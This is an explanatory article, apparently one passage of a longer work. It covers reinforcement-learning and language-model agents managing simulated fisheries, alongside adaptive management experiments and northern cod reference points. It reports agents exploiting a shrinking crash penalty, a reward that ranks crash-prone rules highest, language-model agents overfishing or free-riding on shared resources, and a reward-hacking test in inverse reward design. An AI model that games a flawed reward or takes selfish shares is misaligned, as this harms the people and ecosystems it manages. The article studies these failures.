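Three studies co-written by the Berkeley ecologist Carl Boettiger trained agents by reinforcement learning. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues (2021) used a single stock. In *Pretty Darn Good Control* (2023), Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues added a predator and a competing species. In the 2025 walleye study, Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues returned to one species, but simulated the ages of the fish and gave the agent an imperfect survey.

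| | Single stock (2021) | Food web (2023) | Walleye (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated system | One stock whose growth varies at random | Four versions, from one species to two competing prey and their predator | Fish of 20 ages, with a huge generation of young in 2.5% of years |
| Observations | Exact stock size | Exact size of every stock | Survey biomass, with or without the average weight of the fish, each typically 10% off |
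| Action | Yearly quota | Fishing rate for each fished species | Share of the stock to catch |
| Reward | Catch, discounted over time | Catch, minus 100/t if any species nearly dies out in year t | Total catch, or each year's catch to the power 0.6 (which favours steady catches), or catch of fish older than ten |
| Classical rules | Best fixed stock to leave in the sea | Best fixed fishing rate, best fixed stock to leave | Best fixed rate, Canada's default sloping rule, a computer-tuned sloping rule |
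| Did the agent beat the best of them? | No, it tied | Only when the fleet fished both prey | Only for trophy fish, and only if it knew the average weight |

The best harvest rule for a single stock is already known from theory, so the 2021 study could compare the agent's performance with it. The agent found a nearly optimal rule by trial and error, without knowing the growth equation, and its score over 100 simulated runs was indistinguishable from the optimum.

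Lapeyrolerie and colleagues also asked what the trained agent would have advised for Argentine hake, which declined between 1986 and 2014. The agent would have set much lower quotas over most of that period and eventually closed the fishery. The classical rule also closes a fishery when the stock falls below its target, so this result is more evidence that the historical catches were too high than an argument for machine learning.

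In the food web, the agent did better than both classical rules when the fleet fished both prey. Most runs that ended early did so because the predator nearly died out. The agent cut fishing on the prey when the predator became scarce, which neither a fixed rate nor a rule that leaves a fixed stock of each prey can do. But the agent had more information than the classical rules used, and a hand-written rule that responded to the predator might have done as well.

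The walleye study helps to separate the effect of learning from the effect of extra information, because one version of the agent used only the biomass, as the classical rules did. That version scored 250 for total catch, against 253 for the tuned sloping rule, and 93 for trophy fish, against 96 for the best fixed rate. When the agent was also given the average weight, it scored 127 for trophy fish. It had learned to wait after a huge generation was born until those fish were large, and in one run it then caught about three-quarters of the stock in a single year. No classical rule in the comparison could wait like this, because biomass alone doesn't distinguish many small fish from a few large ones.

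Extra information did not always help. When the reward favoured steady catches, the agent given the average weight scored 391, and the agent without it scored 402. Both scores are averages over 500 runs, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The first agent could have matched the higher score by ignoring the weights, so the shortfall is a failure of learning. Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues attribute it to noise in the survey and think longer training would help.

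### Rewards that can favour a crash

The reward in the food-web study is flawed because its penalty for a species nearly dying out shrinks over time. The penalty is 100/t, where t is the year, so it takes away 10 points in year 10 but only 1 point in year 100 and half a point in year 200, when the simulation ends. By the logistic formula, each prey species could yield at most 0.25 points a year. A crash in year 100 therefore loses the agent about as many points as it could earn in two good years of fishing, plus the points from catches lost afterwards.

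The flaw in the reward shows in the results for fixed fishing rates. In the hardest version of the food web, where one prey's growth rate gradually halves, a fairly large share of runs with the highest-scoring fixed rate ended in a near-extinction. Lower rates prevented most of these crashes but scored worse. If people wanted all three species to survive, the reward ranked the rules in the wrong order. The trained agent found a rule that scored well and rarely caused a crash, so a developer who looked only at the agent would not have noticed the flaw.

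In the one-species version, the agent also learned to fish hard when the stock was very small. Once a crash is unavoidable, the penalty is the same whether or not any fish remain, so catching them adds to the score. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues think this habit was left over from early in training, when crashes were common. It did little harm in the simulations because the trained agent hardly ever let the stock get that small, but it could do a lot of harm in a real fishery where the stock is already depleted when the agent takes over.

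The 2021 study contains a milder case. Besides the fishery, it simulated an ecosystem that slowly deteriorates toward a tipping point, beyond which it falls into a much poorer state. The reward was the benefit people get from the ecosystem minus the cost of protecting it, which grew with the square of the effort. In the long run, the agent did better than a rule of thumb that offset each year's deterioration. But in 3 of 100 runs the ecosystem came close to its lowest state, and the agent then stopped all protection. Stopping may well be correct under this reward, because restoring the ecosystem could cost more than the benefits it would bring. Someone who thinks the ecosystem has value apart from its yearly benefits would need a different reward.

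### The forecast trap

In all three studies, the researchers tested each agent in the kind of simulated world it had trained in. When Montealegre-Mora and colleagues altered the food web's parameters to check their result, they retrained the agent each time. The results therefore provide little evidence of how an agent performs when its simulator is wrong, as any simulator of a real sea will be.

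Boettiger has warned of a "forecast trap", in which a model that predicts better leads to worse decisions. Training the agent in whichever model predicts the stock best may therefore be an inadequate precaution.

Suppose the imaginary stock (r = 0.4, K = 1,000 kt) has been overfished for so long that scientists have only ever seen it at about 250 kt, where it grows by 75 kt a year. They have two models to choose from:

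| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | r = 0.6, K = 500 kt | r = 0.6, K = 1,000 kt |
| Predicted growth at 250 kt (true value 75 kt) | 75 kt | 112.5 kt |
| Stock the model recommends | 250 kt | 500 kt |
| Yearly catch it promises there | 75 kt | 150 kt |
| Yearly catch the fleet really gets | 75 kt | 100 kt |

Model A predicts perfectly, while Model B's predictions are always 50% too high. But Model B has the right carrying capacity, so it gives the right target stock size. Managers who followed it would close the fishery for less than three years and then catch a third more fish every year. Managers who trust Model A never discover this, because they keep the stock at the one size where Model A is exactly right, and each year's accurate forecast makes them more confident in it.

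An agent trained on Model A would hold the stock at 250 kt even if its reward were perfect and it learned flawlessly. Managers want models that lead to good decisions, and forecast accuracy is a proxy for that. They can compare models more directly by testing the rule derived from each model in all the others. In this example, Model B's rule would perform poorly in Model A, because a stock that can't exceed 500 kt never supplies a surplus above that size. Managers wouldn't learn from this comparison which model is right, but they would see that the choice matters.

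*Pretty Darn Good Control* argues that an approximate solution to a realistic model can be better than an exact solution to a simple one. Its food-web results support this, but only if the realistic model is true, because the researchers used that model to score the rules.

### Five language models and one lake

A language model can manage a simulated fishery without being trained on it, because it can read the rules. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose their catches, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but if fewer than 5 tons remain, the stock collapses for good. The agents can therefore take 10 tons each, or 50 tons in total, in every month of the 12-month simulation.

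Each model played 15 times, five in the fishery and ten in two other settings with the same mathematics (a shared pasture and a polluted river).

| Model | Runs that collapsed | Average survival in months |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47% | 9.3 |
| Claude-3 Opus | 53% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 60% | 6.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 80% | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 93% | 3.9 |
| Eight others, including GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B | 100% | 1.0 to 1.8 |

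These scores are now history, since developers have replaced all of these models. The reasons for the failures are still of interest.

GovSim measures an agent's success by its own catch. Five agents that empty the lake in the first month get 20 tons each, while five that each take 10 tons a month get 120 tons each. The measure therefore strongly favours restraint for the group as a whole.

An agent has no incentive to hold back alone. Each ton it leaves in the lake becomes two tons, but if all five agents then empty the lake in equal shares, it gets back only 0.4 tons. No agent has a reason to leave fish in the final month, so none has a reason to do so in the month before, and so on back to the start. Five perfectly selfish agents that knew when the game would end would therefore empty the lake at once. A single agent in charge of all five boats would get both tons back, so it would fish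 sustainably until the last month. A developer could give five agents the same incentive by rewarding each one for the group's total catch, so a better reward can sometimes prevent a failure of coordination.

The 2024 models seem to have failed for the simpler reason that they were bad at working out a sustainable harvest. When Piatti and colleagues asked them individually how much to harvest, with no group to negotiate with, even the best chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. Differences in this skill accounted for 92% of the variation between models in average survival time. Stronger models tend to be better at everything, so the correlation doesn't prove that this skill was the cause. But a model that miscalculates the sustainable amount on its own can overfish without a selfish motive.

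Piatti and colleagues tried changing several things:

- They added a sentence to each agent's memory stating how much everyone could take before the stock would shrink. Average survival rose by four months. They call this "universalization", after the moral question of what would happen if everybody did the same. The sentence also did the arithmetic for the agents, and that may be why it helped.
- They stopped the agents from talking. The four most successful models then overused the resource by 22% more.
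- They let four GPT-4o agents fish together for three months, then added a newcomer with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of runs that survived fell from 53% to 33%.

The newcomer experiment is the most relevant to reward specification because it changed an agent's objective. Giving one agent in five a narrower objective was enough to cause serious damage, although in some runs the others persuaded it to take less.

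Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishery runs in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* and added newer models, which did better. Large models could sustain the lake with or without the extra sentence, while small ones failed without it. DeepSeek-V3 was among the best, and in mixed groups it could lead the weaker GPT-4o-mini to fish more sustainably. The team ran each setup only three to five times, so small differences between models mean little.

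*Theory of Scene* (2026) has agents work out how their roles and the shared resource are related before they act. In one example, five agents each decide to take 10 tons in the first month without anyone proposing it. One agent took the right amount even though it reasoned from a logistic growth curve, which is the wrong model for this lake. With r = 1 and K = 100, the maximum growth on that curve is 25 tons a month, half of what GovSim's doubling rule allows.

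But better reasoning does not remove the incentive to act selfishly. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents contributed to a common fund and could pay to punish those who didn't. Models built for reasoning avoided paying to punish and took advantage of others' contributions more often than other models. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) also cites earlier experiments showing that capable models can fail to cooperate even when they lose nothing by coordinating. It recommends comparing a group's results with what a single planner could have achieved, to show whether the resource could have lasted at all.

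*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) let five agents write their own fishing rules, with powers to fine members, move resources between them or expel them. When fish were plentiful, self-government raised the share of groups in which all five survived by 22.5 percentage points. When there were too few fish to feed all five, the advantage disappeared. Longer reasoning and initial group savings each helped somewhat. Such a failure is not evidence of a bad reward or poor cooperation, because no way of sharing that month's fish would have fed everyone.

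Researchers who use GovSim also have to decide what counts as success. Piatti and colleagues reported several measures, including survival, total catch and equality, arguing that no single number could describe the result. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which tested GPT-4.1 and three other models, combines several such measures into one weighted score that emphasises survival. A single score makes comparisons easier, but a developer who trained agents on it would be adopting its weights as an objective.

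### Keeping a quantity within a range

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested language models one at a time, which rules out coordination as a cause of failure. They gave two small models simple tasks that lasted 100 steps and reported the reward after each step.

In the task most like a fishery, two models each harvested potatoes that regrew faster when more of them remained, up to a limit. Neither wiped out the crop. One let it reach its maximum size and then harvested too little, while the other harvested so much that it slowed the regrowth.

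Another task was to keep a bodily measure close to a target while random events pushed it up or down. The reward penalized too much as heavily as too little. Both models mostly managed this with one measure. With two independent measures, they often pushed one far above its target, and one model consumed more at every step. Sometimes a model stopped correcting a measure.

In the last task, models divided up to 10 units per step between two goods, and each additional unit of a good brought a smaller reward. Both models often put everything into one good. For example, if the reward for each good were the square root of its total, splitting 1,000 units evenly over 100 steps would earn 2 × √500 ≈ 44.7, while putting them all into one good would earn √1,000 ≈ 31.6. Telling the models that balance was beneficial improved their results considerably but did not prevent every failure.

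Pihlakas and Kuriakose liken these patterns to a "runaway optimiser". The reward in the tests did not encourage runaway behaviour, which scored lower than balance. The models also seemed to understand the tasks, because they often did well for many steps before going wrong. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a companion article by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, adds that the models usually did not recover, and that the text was still far shorter than the models could process.

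They offer several explanations. A model may copy its own recent actions instead of responding to the current state, so a few rising numbers could lead to an endless rise even if the model has no drive to maximise. Or the models' original training may have added up different rewards in a way that favoured concentrating on one. If so, the fault would lie in an earlier reward specification. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. The instructions may also have contributed, since every prompt told the model to "optimise for the best rewards". Running the same tasks without that phrase would be an easy way to check.

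Averages hide this kind of failure because the runs went wrong at different steps, and a model might overshoot on one measure in one run and on the other in the next. Pihlakas and colleagues therefore found the logs of individual runs more informative than combined plots. Averages could mislead a fisheries manager in the same way. If one stock is at 150% of its target and another is at 50%, their average is on target.

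## Learning by deliberate experiment

As in the forecast trap, managers who keep a stock at one size learn almost nothing about how it would behave at another. Suppose a stock has stayed at 500 kt for years while the fleet has caught 100 kt a year. Many Schaefer curves fit that record, including these three:

| Carrying capacity, K | Growth rate, r | BMSY | Yearly growth at 500 kt | At 525 kt | At 700 kt |
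|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 kt | 0.60 | 375 kt | 100 kt | 94.5 kt | 28 kt |
| 1,000 kt | 0.40 | 500 kt | 100 kt | 99.8 kt | 84 kt |
| 2,000 kt | 0.27 | 1,000 kt | 100 kt | 103.3 kt | 121 kt |

The fleet could fish harder if K is 750 kt, but managers should let the stock double if K is 2,000 kt. Natural ups and downs in the stock don't help much in telling which value is right. When the stock drifts up to 525 kt, the predictions from the two values differ by less than 9 kt, while a survey that is typically 10% off has an error of about 50 kt. At 700 kt the predictions differ by 93 kt, which a few years of surveys would probably reveal, but managers who succeed in holding the stock at 500 kt never see it reach that level.

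Even a long and eventful record may not separate the effects of different causes, because they have often changed together. Lake trout in North America's Great Lakes collapsed while fishing and an invasive parasite, the sea lamprey, were both increasing sharply. Walters (1997), in *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems*, uses this case to show that several models can fit history equally well yet predict different results from a new policy.

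### Passive and active learning

The ecologists Carl Walters and C. S. Holling developed adaptive management in the mid-1970s. According to *Adaptive management*, a review by Lucy Rist and colleagues, Walters and Holling were partly reacting to failed attempts to predict ecosystems by modelling alone.

In passive adaptive management, managers act on the model they think is best and correct it when events surprise them. *Application of an experimental approach to management of a tropical multispecies fishery* (Sainsbury, 1991) gives the example of the North Sea, where fishing fell during both world wars. The first of these accidental experiments convinced scientists that overfishing was real.

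In the active form, managers may accept a smaller catch now for what they will learn. *Frequencies of decision making and monitoring in adaptive resource management* treats this as a series of decisions in which managers track the state of the stock and the probability of each rival model, and each action can change both.

### How much is a closure worth?

Suppose a different stock yields 60 kt a year. There is an even chance that past fishing depleted it and that closing the fishery for five years would raise the yield to 100 kt. Otherwise, the yield would return to 60 kt after the closure. Over 30 years, the closure gives up 5 × 60 = 300 kt of catch and adds an expected 0.5 × 40 × 25 = 500 kt in the 25 years after reopening, so it is worth trying.

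At a discount rate of 10% a year, the closure loses about 227 kt and gains only about 113 kt, because the losses come first. It breaks even at a rate of about 3.7%.

At 10%, finding out whether the stock is depleted also has no value, because the answer wouldn't change what managers do. Even if they knew for certain that it was depleted, a closure would gain 225 kt and lose 227 kt, so they still wouldn't close the fishery.

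Managers can also experiment on part of a stock. Suppose the fish live on ten separate, identical grounds. Managers close one ground for five years, and if its yield rises, they close the other nine for the next five years. At a discount rate of 5%, closing all ten at once loses 39 kt on average, while the trial gains 42 kt. The trial does better because managers give up the catch from the other nine grounds only after learning that closure raises yield.

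This reasoning holds only if one ground behaves like the whole. In 1976 Walters and Ray Hilborn recommended fishing less for sockeye salmon in Canada's Fraser River to see whether the stocks would rebuild. Government biologists proposed a cheaper test at one or a few spawning sites. Walters and Hilborn objected that a small test would miss what might be the main benefit, the spread of salmon into spawning grounds that had been empty for decades. The history of pink salmon in the same river gives their objection some support. A landslide had nearly eliminated them from the upper river early in the twentieth century. Walters reports that a few thousand spawners appeared in one tributary there in the early 1950s, and that several million were returning by the late 1980s.

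### Trawls and sponges on the North West Shelf

Taiwanese trawlers began fishing the shelf off north-western Australia in 1972, and within two years they were trawling for about 80,000 hours a year. Australia took control of these waters in 1979. Between the early 1960s and 1983, the total weight of fish hardly changed, but emperors and snappers fell from 40–60% of it to about 10%, while threadfin bream and lizardfish rose from about 10% to about 25%.

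A small Australian fishery that used baited traps depended on emperors and snappers. To let it grow, Australia might have to give up the trawlers' licence fees, worth A$500,000 a year, without knowing whether the fish would come back. Sainsbury proposed four explanations for the change, all consistent with the data:

- Each group of fish responded to trawling on its own, and emperors and snappers could not withstand much of it.
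- Emperors and snappers had kept the other fish scarce until trawlers removed them.
- Bream and lizardfish were holding back the emperors and snappers.
- Trawls were removing the sponges and other large seabed animals among which emperors and snappers live.

Photographs from a camera on the research trawl gave some support to the habitat explanation. Emperors appeared in 2.1% of the frames with large seabed animals and in 0.3% of those without. The difference shows where emperors live, but not that a lack of sponges caused their decline.

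Sainsbury made two versions of each explanation and gave all eight the same starting probability. He then simulated the surveys that each version would produce under different policies. He updated the probabilities with Bayes' theorem, multiplying each version's starting probability by how likely that version made the survey results, then rescaling the products so that they summed to one. He used the updated probabilities to calculate which policy managers would choose and how much it would earn, discounted at about 5%. He also allowed an even chance that the trap fishery would never expand in such a remote region.

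| Policy | Expected value, A$ million |
|---|---|
| Keep trawling indefinitely | 10.0 |
| Switch immediately to the trap fishery that looks best | 35.4 |
| Keep trawling for five years with yearly surveys, then decide | 35.6 |
| Stop all fishing for two years, use traps for three, then decide | 37.4 |
| Do the same on half the shelf and keep trawling the other half | 40.6 |
| Learn the right explanation immediately, at no cost | 45.8 |

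Perfect knowledge would have been worth A$10.4 million more than switching immediately, and the half-shelf experiment gained half of that after its costs. Managers learned very little from surveys done while trawling continued. In the simulations, experiments shorter than about five years often pointed to the wrong explanation, and those longer than about 15 years often cost more than the extra knowledge was worth.

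Managers only needed the experiment to show whether the habitat explanation was right. If it was, the best fishing mortality for the traps was 0.6, and the fishery would be worth about twice as much as at 0.2. Under any of the other three explanations, 0.2 was the best of the rates considered.

State officials liked the proposal, but federal officials at first saw nothing wrong with the existing arrangement. Together they closed part of the shelf to foreign trawlers in 1985 and another part in 1987, which left three areas with different histories. Sainsbury acknowledges that the officials never formally adopted adaptive management and had other reasons for the closures too. Fish became more abundant in the closed areas. In 1988 Australian trawlers unexpectedly moved in, and managers had to restrict them to keep some ground untrawled.

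*Long-term recovery of trawled marine communities* (Keesing, Althaus and colleagues, 2021) dates the planned experiment to 1986–1991 and reports that seabed habitats and fish stocks both improved. The habitat explanation predicts this, but five years is a short test because Sainsbury's model assumed that seabed animals take six or ten years to grow to 25 cm.

Keesing and colleagues surveyed 100 sites in 2017 and found mixed results for sponges. Inshore of the trawling grounds, sponges made up more than 10% of the visible seabed life at 65% of sites, compared with 57% in the earlier surveys. In one area now closed to fishing, sponges exceeded 5% at only one of eight sites, although they had exceeded 10% at 12 of 22 earlier sites there. The sample of eight sites was small, and nearly all of them were fine sand, while about a third of the earlier sites had a lot of coarse sand. Part of the apparent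 decline may therefore be due to where the ship sampled.

### Line fishing on the Great Barrier Reef

The North West Shelf experiment had only three areas, so a chance local event in one of them could be mistaken for an effect of trawling. The Great Barrier Reef has many similar reefs, so researchers can repeat each treatment. An early plan for a line-fishing experiment there grouped reefs into clusters and assigned five reefs in each cluster to different treatments. One of the five would stay closed throughout for comparison. If necessary, researchers would also fish the open reefs themselves so that at least 60% of the target fish were caught each year.

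The experiment was under way by 1997. According to Walters, environmental groups bitterly opposed it and argued that the authorities should close more reefs and study the effects of fishing with computer models. The final report, *The Effects of Line Fishing on the Great Barrier Reef* (Mapstone, Davies and colleagues, 2004), covers the effects of fishing and possible management strategies.

A larger set of closures provides separate evidence on what happens when fishing stops. In 2004 the authorities raised the protected share of the reef from under 5% to more than 30%. The Australian Institute of Marine Science (AIMS) found 122% more coral trout by weight on protected reefs than on fished ones. The weight of coral trout rose on closed reefs and stayed stable on fished reefs that escaped a major cyclone, although AIMS researchers had worried that boats displaced from the closed reefs would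 deplete the others. The rise makes it unlikely that the closed reefs had more coral trout only because they were better to begin with.

### Why most programmes never ran an experiment

Experiments like these are rare. Walters took part in 25 planning exercises over 20 years. Seven led to large experiments, and only two of those had adequate controls and replication. Most of the rest disappeared or turned into endless refinement of models. In *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?*, Walters (2007) put the total at more than 100 attempts at adaptive management, most of which never led to an experiment. A later structured review, *Adaptive management of biological systems*, says the approach has arguably only rarely improved outcomes for biodiversity. These reviews are good evidence that experiments are hard to start, but much weaker evidence about how much people learn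 from those that run.

Cost is part of the reason. Releasing fewer hatchery salmon in British Columbia to see whether wild ones survived better could have cost fishers $10 million to $100 million a year. Discounting makes such costs harder to justify. Walters observes that experiments seldom appear worthwhile at the usual discount rates of 3% or more. The closure example, which breaks even at 3.7%, roughly fits this pattern.

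But policies that managers learn nothing from can be expensive too. On the Columbia River, dam operators released more water in spring to help young salmon reach the sea, at a cost of over $40 million a year in lost electricity. Hatcheries, habitat and survival at sea were also changing, so nobody could tell whether the extra water helped. Walters suggested alternating high and normal flows from year to year, which would have cost roughly half as much and let managers learn far more.

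Experiments also threaten people's interests. Walters describes officials who believe that admitting uncertainty will destroy their credibility, and scientists who see field experiments as competition for research money. Delay is often the rational choice for a politician, because the problem may go away or become someone else's. Walters calls the behaviour of some of these groups "deplorable self-interest". He was an advocate whose proposals had often lost, so his account of their motives deserves some caution. Some opponents had a good case. In the Florida Everglades, restoring natural water flows could harm the snail kite, a bird that has done well in the artificially regulated pools.

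Even when managers act, they often fail to collect the data needed to learn from the result. In the 1980s the authorities closed Boult Reef, part of the Great Barrier Reef, to test whether closures work, but *Boult Reef Replenishment Study* (Beinssen, 1990) had no data on how many fish were there when it closed. *A visual survey of demersal biota in the Cairns section* describes most closures as lacking data from before the closure, monitoring afterwards and comparable open areas. California law required an adaptive approach to evaluating the state's marine reserves, but in a comment on *New Paper Shows Participatory Adaptive Management Leads to Environmental Learning Outcomes*, Walters writes that many people helped choose the sites and few were committed to the monitoring.

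Finally, somebody has to run the experiment for years. The 2007 review lists a lack of such people as one of three main causes of failure, along with too little money for monitoring and decision-makers' reluctance to admit uncertainty. Most of the experiments that Walters saw get started had one lead agency and a few dedicated staff. CRC Reef, the research centre responsible for the line-fishing project, credited Bruce Mapstone's leadership and the project's close contact with people who used the reef.

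### When the reward itself is uncertain

Managers can be wrong about their objectives as well as about the fish stock. Williams and Brown (2018), in *Double-Loop Learning in Adaptive Management*, call for learning about both, and find that work on the elements of the decision lags behind work on the resource. Reinforcement learning has a similar gap. An agent explores to learn which actions score well, but it normally takes the scoring rule as given.

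*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence about what the developer wants. The developer wrote it with certain situations in mind, so it is good evidence of what they want in those situations but poor evidence of what they want in others.

In their method, a list of features φ describes the result of each course of action, such as tonnes caught and predators left. A reward gives each feature a weight. The agent first works out φ̃, the average features it would produce by optimising the written weights w̃ in the training world. It then assumes that the developer was more likely to write w̃ if this behaviour scores well on the true weights w. The probability of each possible w is then

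P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × e^(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

P(w) is the starting probability, and β is how good the agent assumes the developer is at writing rewards. Z(w) corrects for weights that would give a high score to almost any behaviour.

If a feature never appeared in training, its weight could not have affected the behaviour there, so the written reward is not evidence of what that weight should be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in Lavaland, a grid world in which a robot heads for a target and should stay off the grass. The training map had only dirt, grass and the target, but the test maps were 5% lava. A robot that took the reward literally often drove through the lava. With inverse reward design, the robot remained uncertain about lava, planned for the worst plausible weights, and mostly went around it.

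Another experiment tested a form of reward hacking. Two sensors agreed about the terrain in training but disagreed on some new squares in the test, and the written reward used only one of them. The robot treated the two sensors as equally likely to be the one the developer meant, and went to a target that both recognised. A fishing agent could treat trawlers' catch rates and a research survey the same way, and prefer policies that score well on both measures.

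In a harder version, the robot saw each square only as a list of 50 numbers and had no lava detector. It still mostly avoided lava when the reward was a function of those numbers. When the reward depended on a classifier's labels, every method did worse, partly because the classifier could label lava as the target.

The planning rule matters as much as the inference. Suppose a developer rewards an agent with one point per kilotonne of yearly catch, and trains it in a simulated sea where the number of predators never changes. The agent cannot tell whether the developer would deduct 0 or 150 points for losing all the predators, and considers both equally likely. In a real sea where the predators need 600 kt of the fished stock, there are several ways to proceed:

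- An agent that plans for the average deduction, 75 points, catches 100 kt, wipes out the predators and expects to be 25 points ahead.
- An agent that plans for the worst case doesn't fish, because with a deduction of 150 each kilotonne costs more than it earns.
- An agent that can ask the developer first will catch 100 kt if the answer is 0 and nothing if it is 150, for an expected 50 points.

Asking therefore yields 25 more points a year than acting on the average. Planning for the worst case is safer than using the average, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold.

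Worst-case planning also depends on a reference point, so it can protect a healthy sea or preserve a damaged one. The fishing agent stays in port if it measures gains and losses relative to an unfished sea. If it measures them relative to a sea where the predators are already gone, it keeps catching 100 kt, because in the worst case bringing the predators back is worth nothing.

The method also depends on a rough idea of what the true reward could look like. The 2017 version allows only weighted sums of features, so it can't represent a goal that depends on them in a more complicated way. It assumes that the developer's mistakes are random, while real developers may make the same mistake repeatedly.

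Inverse reward design is closer to passive adaptive management than to active, because the agent learns from whatever reward it is given. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, made it active by having the system ask the developer to compare several reward functions, choosing the comparisons that should be most informative. This did substantially better than the original method in test environments. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has the developer write a separate reward for each of several environments and treats them all as evidence about one goal. A fisheries developer could write one reward for a sea with few fish and another for a sea with many predators. Even after all the questions, more than one reward may fit the data, and *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) addresses that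 case.

### When an experiment is too dangerous

Scientists have long debated whether fishing or the environment causes the swings in the number of young Pacific halibut. To find out, managers would have to allow heavy fishing to continue while the stock declined. Walters, who usually favours experiments, accepts that this one would be too costly and risky.

Fishing less is usually a safer experiment than fishing more, and it can also be more informative. For the three curves at the start of this section, raising the stock from 500 to 700 kt separates the predictions by 93 kt, while lowering it to 300 kt separates them by only 40 kt. But fishing less can't show how small a stock can get before it loses the ability to recover. Managers can find that size directly only by letting the stock fall below it, so they have to estimate it from other stocks and keep the stock well above it.

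Walters considers irreversible treatments the worst case, because a mistake destroys whatever was treated, and he recommends looking for a reversible substitute. For example, power plants on the Hudson River were killing fish larvae by drawing them in with cooling water, and environmental groups wanted cooling towers that could cost $1 billion. If the plants instead all shut down for refuelling at the same time every other year, scientists could compare years with high and low losses before anyone built a tower.

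The North West Shelf was unusually suitable for an experiment. Its fish were fairly short-lived and would respond quickly, the trawl fishery earned Australia little, and the trawlers could fish elsewhere. A slow-growing fish such as orange roughy would be a much worse subject, because a mistake could take decades to notice and longer to repair.

An AI agent that sets quotas could run experiments too, and developers can restrict how it explores. *Information Structures for Causally Explainable Decisions* describes methods that search for better decisions while avoiding combinations with heavy penalties. But an agent that makes only small changes to a familiar policy will learn little, just as managers learn little when their stock only drifts from 500 to 525 kt. Penalties also can't protect predators that the reward omits. It is far safer for the agent to ask the developer about predators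 before fishing, but it can do this only if it tracks predator numbers.

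## Changing the reference points: northern cod from 2010 to 2026

Managers who learn something new about a stock, from an experiment or a longer record, may need to change what they aim for. But lowering a reference point improves a stock's official status just as more fish would. Northern cod went from "critical" in 2021 to "healthy" in 2026, partly because of a lower reference point and partly, it seems, because there were more cod.

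### The limit falls by more than half

In 2010, Canada's fisheries department set the limit reference point for northern cod, which had collapsed in 1992, at the stock's average spawning biomass in the 1980s, the last period with a medium number of young fish. In 2021 the department estimated the spawning stock at 411 kt, or 52% of the limit, which puts the limit at about 790 kt.

Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern (2J3KL) Atlantic Cod Assessment Framework* (2024) describes how scientists revised the limit reference point in October 2023. (2J3KL is the code for the stock's area.) They used old catch and tagging records to move the start of the assessment model from 1983 back to 1954, and added surveys of juvenile cod and an index of capelin, the cod's main prey. The longer record let them estimate how recruitment depends on spawning stock and use that relationship to calculate BMSY.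 They set the new limit at 40% of BMSY, in line with national policy.

The new model's estimate for 2021, 368 kt of cod, was slightly lower than the old model's, but it was 1.16 times the new limit, which implies a limit of about 317 kt. The department wrote that the status had changed because the limit fell, not because the model estimated more cod. Under the new model and limit, the stock had been out of the critical zone since 2016.

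Later documents are less clear about the size of the change. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2024* (2024) describes the old limit as "roughly 40% higher" than the new one. *Assessment of the Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock in NAFO Divisions 2J3KL* (Regular, Skanes and colleagues, 2025) repeats this but also calls the new limit roughly 40% lower, which would make the old one 67% higher. Neither description fits the published ratios, since the old limit of 790 kt is about two and a half times the new limit of 317 kt. The new limit was about 40% of the old one, so the phrase may have started as a slip. Another possible explanation is that the new model gives a lower average for the 1980s, but the department reported that the two models' biomass estimates from 1980 onward were effectively the same.

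### Three assessments and three histories

As an immediate consequence of the revision, the government lifted the moratorium in 2024 and allowed total removals of 21,317 tonnes. That year's assessment had estimated a 22% chance that the stock was still below its new limit, and less than an even chance that it would grow at any catch level, including zero. With removals of about 20,000 tonnes a year, the stock had a 49% chance of being below the limit by 2027.

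Fisheries and Oceans Canada then published two more assessments, *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2025* (2025) and *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026). The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published figures.

| Assessment | Spawning stock | Ratio to the limit | Implied limit | Ratio to the old limit of 790 kt |
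|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 342 kt | 1.24 | 276 kt | 0.43 |
| 2025 | 524 kt | 2.02 | 259 kt | 0.66 |
| 2026 | 542 kt | 2.28 | 238 kt | 0.69 |

Between the first and last assessments, the biomass estimate rose by 58%. The ratio of biomass to the limit rose more, by 84%, because the limit fell by another 14%. Under the old limit of 790 kt, the stock would still be critical in 2026, since even the top of that year's confidence interval is only 696 kt.

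In September 2025 the department defined the healthy zone as starting at 80% of BMSY, which is twice the limit. That year's assessment put this threshold at about 519 kt and the stock at 524 kt, 1% above it. The 80% follows the department's policy guidelines, so there is no sign that anyone chose it to suit this stock, but the department did set the threshold after it knew the stock's estimated size. The 2026 assessment then lowered the estimate of 2025 biomass to 449 kt, or 1.89 times the limit. By the newer figures, the stock was not yet healthy when it was first rated healthy, but it had a 70% probability of being healthy at the start of 2026.

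In June 2026 the department raised the commercial quota from 38,000 to about 59,000 tonnes, a 55% increase, according to VOCM's *DFO says Northern Cod in ‘Healthy Zone,’ Quotas Increased in 2J-3KL* (2026).

The estimates for earlier years also moved, and by much more than the limit did:

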